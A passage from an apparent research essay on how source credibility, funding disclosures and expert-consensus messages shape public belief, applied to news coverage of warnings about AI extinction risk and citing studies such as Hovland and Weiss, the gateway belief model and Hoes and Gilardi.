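The source made a large difference at first. On submarines, the net change in opinion was 36% when the article was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to Pravda. The students learned about as much from the distrusted sources, answering 82% of factual questions correctly compared with 84% for the trusted ones, so they had evidently understood the articles but withheld their agreement. Four weeks later, the trusted sources were no longer more persuasive.

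Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought it could happen when people stop connecting the source with the argument, even if they still remember the source. The evidence for the rise is fairly weak. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and the significance test compared the rise for distrusted sources with the fall for trusted ones, so it doesn't show that the rise alone was more than chance. Every article in the experiment named a source, so the results can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so.

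Some later reviewers doubted that the sleeper effect was real. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available experiments and found that the delayed rise in persuasion was larger when the arguments and the reason for distrust both made a strong first impression, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned about the source after the message. Albarracín later told the Illinois News Bureau that the effect occurred when people concentrated on the arguments and "the source was an afterthought".

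A headline that begins "Godfather of AI warns" puts the source first. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that one brings the other to mind, which may be true of Geoffrey Hinton and extinction from AI. Readers are more likely to forget a line at the end of an opinion piece disclosing that its author owns shares in an AI company. They may discount the piece when they read it but remember only its argument a month later.

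### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested what happens when speakers take a position their audience doesn't expect. Wood describes the experiment in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a small town whose main employer risked polluting the local river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech calling for major changes to the company's waste disposal.

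Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to industry, and others that the lawyer had past ties to environmental groups. The researchers also varied the speech's audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when it went against the lawyer's background or the audience's wishes. Participants could then see no obvious reason for the lawyer's position except the facts about the river.

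The two variations correspond to different kinds of bias. A lawyer who has spent years with environmentalists may have a distorted picture of the problem, which Wood calls a knowledge bias, and participants considered such a speaker sincere but unreliable. A lawyer who tells environmentalists what they want to hear may know better and not say so. This is a reporting bias, and participants considered that speaker insincere. The speech was less persuasive when participants suspected either bias.

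Wood notes that earlier experiments did not always produce the predicted results. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, speakers who took the expected position lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers about whom the audience had no expectations. This result suggests that having an obvious interest may do little to reduce a speaker's influence.

Wood also expected the advantage of an unexpected position to disappear when the position is very far from the audience's own. If people find a claim implausible enough, they may accept almost any explanation for why someone made it other than that it is true. Someone who finds human extinction by AI absurd could dismiss a laboratory's warning as hype and a former employee's warning as bitterness.

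### Labels that name a funder

Doctors regularly have to judge expert sources with a financial stake in the results, because drug companies pay for many clinical trials. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 internists, who specialise in adult medicine, to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trials were and whether the funding statement named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

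Physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, regardless of how good the trial's methods were, according to Medical Xpress (2012). A careful reader would discount a strong company-funded trial less than a weak one, because strong methods leave a company less room to shape the result. The NIH's name also signals authority, and NEJM Clinician reports that it produced the greatest confidence of the three funding statements, so part of the gap may come from trust in the NIH rather than distrust of companies.

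Two other experiments found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real company-funded trials. Naming the company raised the doctors' confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points out of 10. Listing the researchers' financial ties as well lowered it by 0.4 points compared with no disclosure. Neither change was statistically significant, but the experiment was only large enough to detect a big effect. The true reduction from the fuller disclosure could be as much as 1.3 points.

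In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a company had paid for the trial and 4.76 when it mentioned no company. Yet the same psychiatrists rated their agreement that a pharmaceutical company can influence study results at 8.0 out of 10.

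A likely reason for the conflict is that Kesselheim's participants knew the experiment was about funding disclosures, while the French and Dutch doctors did not. Doctors may discount company research when something draws their attention to the funder, and otherwise ignore the disclosure. If readers of AI news behave similarly, the words "who works at OpenAI" in the middle of a sentence may have little effect unless the reporter explains why the employer matters.

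Tijdink and colleagues also varied the result of the trial. In one version the new drug beat an established treatment, and in the other it worked no better and had important side effects. A company that funds a trial and reports the second result acts against its own interest, so readers who reason like the participants in the river experiment should find it especially credible. The psychiatrists trusted the unfavourable result more, by 0.81 points, but the difference was practically the same whether or not a company had paid for the trial. They therefore gave the company no extra credit for publishing bad news about its own drug. They may have missed the funding label, or they may have thought that disappointing results are more often true.

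### What Americans think of AI scientists and companies

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports survey results from a panel of American adults run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Participants rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities. Ratings for four of the qualities appear below, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is always more favourable. The climate ratings date from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

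| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists were rated lowest overall. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to low ratings for prudence, and specifically to the belief that AI research has unintended consequences. AI scientists scored lowest on that item, but they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by only 0.26 on competence. Americans evidently think that AI scientists know their subject, but they are less sure about the scientists' motives and judgement.

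People who give AI scientists low ratings do not necessarily dismiss their warnings. Someone who thinks AI research keeps causing unforeseen problems may distrust a researcher's reassurance but believe the same researcher's warning. Respondents rated AI scientists as a single group, so the survey cannot show whether people distinguish a university professor from an OpenAI engineer.

Political views made little difference for AI scientists in 2025, when the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Reporters can therefore quote an AI scientist without losing one party's supporters, which can happen when they quote a climate scientist. This could change if the parties take opposing positions on AI.

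Polls that mention organisations suggest that people distinguish companies from independent researchers. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure was 20%. But Gallup asked about businesses in general, so respondents may have been thinking of a bank that uses a chatbot rather than the companies that build advanced AI.

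Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted. One in five respondents trusted nobody. But the 15% who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university and non-profit researchers.

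People can distrust companies and still support industry funding for AI research. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found that 52% of Americans supported such funding, compared with 47% for federal funding. Some respondents may have preferred not to pay for the research through their taxes. A label such as "university researcher" may also leave out company funding, because prominent AI academics often have industry ties.

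### An experiment with messages about AI

Polls measure general trust, but people may ignore it when they read a specific claim. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Participants read either that AI could greatly reduce energy use in buildings or that its electricity consumption could rival that of whole countries, while a control group read nothing. The researchers attributed each message either to scientific work or to a news article.

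Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The average in the group that read nothing was 8.5, and the messages changed it as follows:

| Message | Attributed to science | Attributed to news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message mattered far more than its source. Brodeur and colleagues asked many other questions about regulation, subsidies and personal use of AI, and found a difference between the two sources only in preferences about AI-enabled fridges. With so many comparisons, that one difference could easily be due to chance.

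This result is weaker evidence against authority cues than it looks. The news articles reported scientific findings, so both versions were based on science, and neither source had an obvious stake in the answer. The text also contained specific figures, such as electricity use equal to Ireland's, which gave participants something to judge besides the source. A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction gives readers much less to evaluate, so they may depend more on who is making it.

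### A prizewinner, an employee and a company

A prizewinner such as Hinton has the strongest sign of expertise. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that many Americans cannot name any living scientist, so many readers will not know his name and will have to rely on the label. "Nobel laureate" is evidence that other scientists admire a person's past discoveries, but not that the person is good at forecasting. "Godfather of AI" adds that the speaker is warning about their own creation, which should make the warning more persuasive if readers reason as they did about the lawyer.

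It is uncertain how much either label adds, because Brodeur and colleagues compared scientific work with a news article, and Oppenheimer and Pravda differed in much more than prestige. A better test would attribute the same warning to "a Nobel laureate", "a computer scientist" or "the godfather of AI", without a name, and ask participants how likely they think catastrophe is and how many experts they think agree. The second question matters because readers could mistake one laureate's view for the view of the field.

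Famous scientists often call for specific policies, which could make them look like campaigners. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this by showing Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a research finding to a call for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility stayed high in five cases, including a call for limits on power plants' carbon emissions. It fell only when the scientist called for more nuclear power plants, so advocacy itself did not seem to do much harm. By analogy, Hinton could probably call for stricter testing of AI without losing credibility, while a call to ban superintelligence might be riskier.

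An employee who speaks personally has less obvious prestige but more recent knowledge of the systems. Employees can lose their jobs for speaking without permission, so a reporting bias in the company's favour is unlikely. Resigning, as Jacob Coxon did, makes it even less likely. A knowledge bias is still possible, because someone who has worked for years among people who fear extinction may have absorbed their assumptions. The participants in the river experiment would probably have called such a person sincere and still doubted the conclusion. Former employees may also keep shares in the company or have a grievance against it, so a reporter should say whether either applies.

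A company has the most information and the clearest reasons to use it selectively. Readers know roughly how to correct for the company's interest when it reassures the public, but people disagree about which way to correct when it issues a warning.

### Is a company's warning an advertisement or an admission?

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the case that warnings about AI serve as advertising. AI companies need enormous investment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. A technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so companies that warn about it are also telling investors and customers that their product works. Serazio writes that an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Kayser-Bril argues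 that escaping regulation could be another commercial motive.

The opposing argument is that companies rarely tell the public that their products might kill everyone. Such a statement invites regulation and lawsuits and may put off customers and recruits. If a company says so anyway, the simplest explanation may be that its leaders believe it. Courts may treat a statement against interest as more reliable for the same reason, since people seldom say things that harm themselves unless they believe them.

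The two readings differ over how often a company would issue a warning that its leaders don't believe. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company's leaders privately believe their technology could cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that leaders who believed this would warn the public half the time.

| How often leaders who don't believe it would warn | Reader's estimate after a warning |
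|---|---|
| 5% of the time, because warnings are costly | 71% |
| 40% of the time, because warnings sell | 24% |

A warning from an AI company's leaders probably means they are worried if it hurts their business, but it reveals almost nothing about their beliefs if it helps. Either way, the warning is not evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, so a reader who becomes less worried because a company "is just advertising" has overcorrected.

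Serazio argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that it helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to, but does not claim that the warnings are insincere. Most of the admission argument therefore still holds. If Anthropic's Dario Amodei would give the same warning without any commercial benefit, the benefit does not make the warning worse evidence of what he believes.

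Several observations would help to separate the two readings:

| Observation | Favours advertising | Favours admission |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the warning | The immense power of future AI | A specific fault in a product already on sale |
| What executives say in private | Less alarming than their public statements | At least as alarming |
| Timing | Shortly before product launches and share sales | After worrying test results, even when the timing is bad for business |
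| What the company gives up | Nothing | It delays a product or accepts rules that cost it more than its rivals |
| Reaction of investors and customers | They become keener | They become warier |

A company's support for regulation is weak evidence of sincerity by itself, because a large company may welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Private statements are better evidence because they have less promotional value. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than elsewhere suggests sincerity, but it comes from one former employee. Internal emails or minutes would be stronger evidence.

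Serazio studied more than seventy commercials for AI and mentions themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If AI companies thought fear of extinction attracted ordinary customers, they could use it in their commercials. Warnings could still be aimed at investors, who care more about how powerful the technology may become. Researchers could test this by checking whether the market value of listed AI companies rises or falls in the hours after a prominent warning, compared with similar days without one.

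Whatever the motive, readers may treat a warning as an admission only if it surprises them. The lawyer's speech gained credibility because it contradicted what participants expected. Warnings from AI executives were unusual in March 2023, but after more than three years of such warnings, many readers probably expect an AI company to talk about danger. The same words might now be less persuasive, even if they go against the company's interests just as much.

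An experiment could randomly assign readers to see either a warning or a reassurance about catastrophic risk, attributed to either an AI company or a university scientist. If readers see company warnings as admissions, the company's warning should move them more than the scientist's, and its reassurance should move them less. If they see both company statements as self-serving, the scientist should be more persuasive in both cases.

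## Experiments that tell people how far experts agree

A reporter can attribute a claim to a whole field instead of quoting one laureate or company. Consensus messages do this with a number, as in "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused global warming is happening." Many experiments have tested this sentence or a close variant. They show how much a change in perceived consensus affects people's own beliefs and the policies they support.

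### The gateway belief model

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed the best-known explanation of how these messages work. People who read that almost all climate scientists agree raise their estimate of how many agree. This makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and more worried about it. Their belief and worry then increase their support for action. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the message doesn't mention policy and, in this model, can affect support only by changing what people think scientists believe.

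The team tested the model on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a survey. In between, people outside the control group saw one of eleven versions of the message, including plain text, a pie chart and metaphors. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points compared with the control group.

The researchers then estimated how much each later answer changed for every one-point change in an earlier one. Belief that climate change is happening, for example, rose by 0.12 points for each extra point of perceived consensus. Multiplying these estimates along the chain gives the message's effect at each step:

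| Answer | Calculation | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | Compared with control group | 12.8 |
| Climate change is happening | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.54 |
| Humans are causing it | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.92 |
| Worry | (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) | 1.25 |
| Support for action | (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) | 0.51 |

A message that raised perceived consensus by almost 13 points therefore raised support for action by about half a point. Average support rose by 1.7 points between the start and end of the survey, but that figure includes the control group, so it doesn't measure the effect of the message.

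van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans. Half read the 97% sentence and half did a word-sorting task. To disguise the purpose of the survey, the researchers also asked about the Apple Watch, drink-driving rules and the new Star Wars film. Perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points among people who read the sentence and by 0.6 points among the others. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for action rose by 0.11 and 0.03 points.

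Worry about global warming rose by 0.28 points among people who read the message, but it also rose by 0.18 points in the control group, who had only sorted words. Answering questions about global warming twice seems to make people report more worry. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the message with almost three times its real effect.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tried a similar message on online volunteers, with 10,527 people in the whole experiment. The table compares the two large tests, with effects in standard deviations:

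| Outcome | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Humans are causing it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

If you picked one person at random from each half of the American experiment, the person who read the message would show the larger rise in perceived consensus about 73% of the time. That person would show the larger rise in support for action about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

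The same pattern appears for other subjects. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022). A single message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12.

The effect on perceived consensus was probably smaller in the 27 countries because participants there started with more accurate estimates. They underestimated scientists' agreement by 12 points on average, compared with about 30 points in the American sample. More than two thirds of the participants in the 27 countries had a university degree, so the wider population of those countries may underestimate agreement by more.

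Većkalov and colleagues also told some participants that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. These participants were no more worried or supportive of action than those told only the 97% figure. Participants had already estimated the share at about 84%, so they learned little from it. A consensus message can correct people's view of experts only if that view is wrong, and the public may not underestimate experts' concern about every subject.

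### Is the effect on policy support too small to matter?

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School argued that the 2015 message had not significantly changed the outcomes that matter. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that it had directly changed key beliefs about climate change. They had predicted only an indirect effect on support for action, through those beliefs, and had found one.

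Researchers can find an indirect effect even when a message makes no visible difference to the outcome. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) told psychology students in New Zealand that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised the students' average estimate of that agreement from 79% to 92%. Their average belief in human-caused climate change was 5.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 5.44 in the control group. Kerr and Wilson still found a significant indirect effect of 0.16 points on belief through perceived agreement.

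That figure comes from multiplying the message's effect on perceived consensus by the strength of the link between perceived consensus and belief. But the researchers assigned only the message at random. Some students may have given high estimates because they already accepted climate change, and the calculation would then count part of that link as an effect of the message. Van der Linden and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing changes in people's answers, but something else could still change both perceived consensus and belief.

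An editor deciding whether to print the figure needs the total effect, which is the difference in outcomes between people who saw the message and people who didn't. The indirect effect is more useful to a psychologist studying how persuasion works. The total effect on support for action was small but statistically significant in the 2019 test. In the 27 countries, the results were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had one. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies of 12,975 people and found a significant effect on support at the end of the chain. A tiny positive effect would be consistent with all of these findings.

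Even this effect comes from a mild question. Participants in the 2019 test said whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change, and it is much easier to agree that people should do more than to support a fuel tax.

Participants were also very well placed to notice the number because they had just guessed it themselves, which most newspaper readers won't have done. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, found that people who guess the level of agreement before seeing the figure give higher estimates afterwards than people who see only the figure.

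The best reply to the objection is that nobody should expect much from one sentence read once. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend repeating the message through many trusted messengers, which could have a larger effect. But opponents would repeat their own messages too, and in the 2017 inoculation experiment a single petition cancelled almost all of the gain in perceived consensus.

### A trial that followed people for nine months

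Most of these experiments end within minutes, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that it can. This Czech study also measured whether people got vaccinated.

Bartoš and colleagues first surveyed Czech doctors, 9,650 of whom replied. Of these, 89% trusted the approved Covid vaccines, but members of the public guessed on average that 61% of doctors did, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers suspect that journalists' habit of balancing one expert against another contributed to this error, though they cannot tell from their data what caused it.

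In March 2021 the researchers showed about half of 2,101 people three charts of the doctors' answers. The charts covered whether doctors trusted the vaccines, wanted one themselves and would recommend one to patients. The other half saw no charts.

Vaccines were still scarce, and the difference between the groups emerged gradually as more people became eligible. From July to November, when any adult could get a vaccine, the vaccination rate was 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts, depending on the statistical adjustments. The lower estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The gap stayed roughly constant until the trial ended. In the control group, 25–30% remained unvaccinated in that period, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about a seventh. A separate polling company and official vaccination certificates confirmed that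 people were telling the truth.

Two weeks after seeing the charts, people estimated doctors' trust only 5 points higher than the control group did, although the average person had been wrong by 28 points. Most people had evidently forgotten the exact figure or never fully believed it. Still, vaccination rose by nearly as many points as perceived trust did. In the 2015 climate experiment, by contrast, support for action rose by one point for every 25 points of perceived consensus.

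The content of the charts may explain part of this difference. Czech participants learned what doctors believed and what they planned to do and recommend, and they had to make a personal decision within months. Someone who reads about climate scientists learns that humans are warming the planet, but must still work out what governments should do about it. News about AI risk resembles the climate case, since few readers will make a decision that affects the outcome.

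Vaccine messages do not always work this well. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports studies from December 2021 in which people who perceived more consensus supported vaccination more. The studies found no evidence that one caused the other. By then, vaccines had been widely available for months in many countries, and people still unvaccinated had probably heard most of the arguments. The Czech participants saw the charts before most of them could get a vaccine, so a consensus message may work best before people make up their minds.

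Only 24% of the doctors contacted for the Czech survey replied, and the others might have been more sceptical about vaccination. But 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, close to the 90% of respondents who had said they wanted to. Surveys of AI researchers lack such a check, because researchers face no equivalent choice that would reveal what non-respondents think about extinction.

### Political identity

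People may also reject a consensus message because it conflicts with their politics. According to Kahan and colleagues' theory of cultural cognition, people interpret evidence to fit their group's values. If so, conservatives who hear that climate scientists agree could become more sceptical.

The large experiments mostly contradict this. In the 2019 test, conservatives and people who doubted global warming raised their estimates of the consensus the most. They had more room to do so, since conservatives' estimates started at 62% and liberals' at 76%. Across the 27 countries, the message also worked better on people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists, probably for the same reason.

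van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people can change their minds about what scientists believe without threatening their own identity. A conservative can accept that 97% of climate scientists agree and still think that the scientists are wrong. This helps to explain why backfires are rare, but also why a large change in perceived consensus produces such a small change in belief. The conservatives' larger rise in perceived consensus did not lead to a reliably larger rise in their belief in global warming.

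Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, accept that conservatives may react against feeling pushed by messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. But when they combined the available experiments, they found no evidence that the messages backfire by moving people further from the consensus view.

### What agreement tells people about the scientists

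Almost all the scientists in a field might agree because skilled people have found the truth, or because the field punishes dissent. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,545 Americans to test which explanation people infer.

The main results come from the 847 people in the control group, who read nothing about climate scientists except the level of agreement. They imagined in turn that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, they rated their own belief, the scientists' skill at finding the truth, and the scientists' bias, meaning how likely the scientists were to take a position regardless of the evidence.

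Each extra percentage point of expert agreement raised people's belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points out of 100. It also raised their ratings of the majority's skill by 0.15 points and of the majority's bias by 0.11 points.

People thought the scientists both more skilled and more biased, which can be rational. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. In an independent field, there is a 90% chance that nearly all scientists would come to accept the claim if it were true, and a 5% chance if it were false. In a conformist field, they would accept it either way.

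| Reader's initial suspicion that the field is conformist | Chance the claim is true, after hearing that nearly all agree | Chance the field is conformist, after hearing the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 19% |
| 60% | 61% | 76% |

Both readers become more convinced of the claim and more suspicious of the field. The second reader learns much less about the claim, so repeating the number more forcefully will do little to persuade them.

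Orchinik and colleagues estimate that 45% of the message's effect on belief came from changes in how people saw the scientists. The estimates in two further samples were 40% and 9%, so the share could be large or small. Of these changes in perception, those in the scientists' perceived skill mattered most in all three samples.

Individuals reacted very differently. For about a quarter of participants, belief in climate change tended to fall as agreement rose. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% of them lowered their belief. This is weak evidence of a widespread backfire, because around half of participants would probably have given a lower answer by chance. Two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, and ratings out of 100 easily vary by more than that.

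Another group first read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. Reading it raised their belief in climate change by 2.4 points, about as much as being told that expert agreement was ten points higher. Reporters may therefore persuade some readers more by explaining how scientists reached a conclusion than by giving a higher percentage of agreement. Reporters would find this hard to do for AI risk, because researchers who estimate the chance of extinction have no long record of successful predictions.

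### When experts agree less

Most consensus messages use figures of 90% or more, but Kerr and Wilson also told some students that 63% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The students' average estimate of this agreement fell from 79% to 67%, but their own belief in climate change was no lower than in the control group. Most of the students already accepted climate change, and the 97% message hadn't changed their beliefs either.

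Other students read that 63% of food scientists agree that genetically modified food is safe to eat. Their average estimate did not change, because they had already guessed 64%. The same percentage can therefore lower perceived consensus on one subject and leave it unchanged on another, depending on what people believed before.

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. The experiment with the 63% message measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A student can go on believing in climate change after learning that a third of scientists disagree, while someone considering a costly policy may treat the same dissent as a reason to wait.

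In an experiment on nuclear power, another subject on which scientists are divided, researchers told some of about 1,600 Americans that 65% of scientists support expanding it, and told others how many Democrats or Republicans do. People who read about scientists raised their estimate of scientists' support by about 9 points more than the others did. But larger increases were associated with lower trust in science and less favourable views of nuclear power, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the message may have backfired.

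The experiment can't show whether the message changed people's views of nuclear power or their trust in science, because the researchers measured these only at the end. People who started with the lowest estimates had the most room to raise them, and they may well have already disliked nuclear power or distrusted science. Everyone also saw a message about support for nuclear power, so there was no comparison group that saw none.

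A review by Gustafson and Rice found that reporting expert disagreement often had negative effects. A later meta-analysis of 43 articles found that telling people experts disagree worsened their attitudes toward the subject by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on how credible they found the information or its source.

### Consensus messages about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus led participants to perceive more agreement among scientists, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI that benefits society. These changes in turn increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it.

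The message worked more through beliefs about AI among participants who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, and more through hope among those who were confident that they could. The results suggest that the gateway belief model can apply to AI, but the reported effects are indirect and have the same problems of interpretation as in the climate research. The messages were also about benefits. A message about catastrophe would have to work through fear or worry instead of hope, and these experiments don't show what frightened people would support.

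An honest message about catastrophic risk could use the 2023 AI Impacts survey: "In a 2023 survey, about four in ten AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction." This is accurate for the survey's general question, but it doesn't convey much of a consensus. Reporting the same answers as "About six in ten saw less than a 10% chance" would probably reassure people, so a fair report would give both figures.

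The same survey found something closer to agreement on safety research. It is accurate to report that "seven in ten AI researchers who replied to a 2023 survey think society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now," and any accurate rewording would still describe a majority view. Like the Czech charts, this statement describes what experts want done. It also avoids combining a share of researchers with a probability, two figures that readers easily confuse. But it doesn't measure concern about catastrophe, since a researcher could want more safety research because of unreliable software or misinformation.

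A message about how far AI experts agree would need to include a number. In their first experiment, Myers and colleagues placed an advertisement about scientific agreement on a mock news page. People who read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agree estimated the share at 62%, no higher than the 63% in the control group. People who read "97.5%" estimated it at 78%. Phrases like "many AI experts fear" are probably even less informative, since they could describe 20% of researchers or 80%.

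Whether the accurate figure would alarm or calm the public depends on what people currently believe. Someone who thinks 20% of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster would raise their estimate on reading "about four in ten", while someone who thinks 70% do would lower it. If AI worked like climate change in the 2019 test, correcting an error of 20 percentage points would change support for action by only about 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect could be larger for AI if people's views are less settled.

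Exaggerating expert agreement, as in "Experts agree that AI threatens humanity," can make a message more persuasive at first. Kerr and Wilson told some students that 97% of food scientists consider genetically modified food safe, a figure they had borrowed from climate change and thought unlikely to reflect the real level of agreement. These students rated the food's safety at 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.02 in the control group. The researchers debriefed everyone afterwards but do not report whether the students then trusted food scientists less.

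Readers who find out that a newspaper exaggerated a survey have reason to trust it less. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a newspaper reports surveys carefully. If careful newspapers exaggerate one survey in ten and careless ones exaggerate six in ten, the reader should lower that 80% to 40% after catching one exaggeration. The newspaper's accurate reports will then be less convincing too.

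Opponents could also easily expose an exaggerated claim. If someone claimed that AI experts agree on extinction, an opponent could quote the AI Impacts survey, in which most researchers expected more good than harm.

Admitting that experts are divided seems to do less harm than exaggerating. It may make a message less persuasive, but the meta-analysis of 43 articles found no significant loss of credibility. Readers may also blame researchers for an exaggeration, suspecting them of conformity or alarmism, even if a journalist or campaigner wrote it. This is a particular concern for AI scientists, because Americans already rate them as less trustworthy than scientists in general.

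## Experiments with messages about AI risk

The experiments on scientific consensus about AI used messages about its benefits. Other researchers have shown people warnings about AI, including warnings of extinction. These researchers usually ask participants for their own views of the risk and rarely ask what they believe experts think.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

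Many critics of extinction coverage say that it distracts from harm AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a position that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Tim van Erven, the researcher who regretted answering the AI Impacts survey, told *Scientific American* that vague talk of extinction is a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

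Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five headlines about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

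Participants rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings:

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
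| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold, about three of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also applied a stricter standard. Asterisks mark the results that meet it.

In February, ratings of immediate harm rose, whereas they should have fallen if the extinction headlines had distracted people. The only sign of distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but that result narrowly missed the stricter standard. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever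 headlines they had read.

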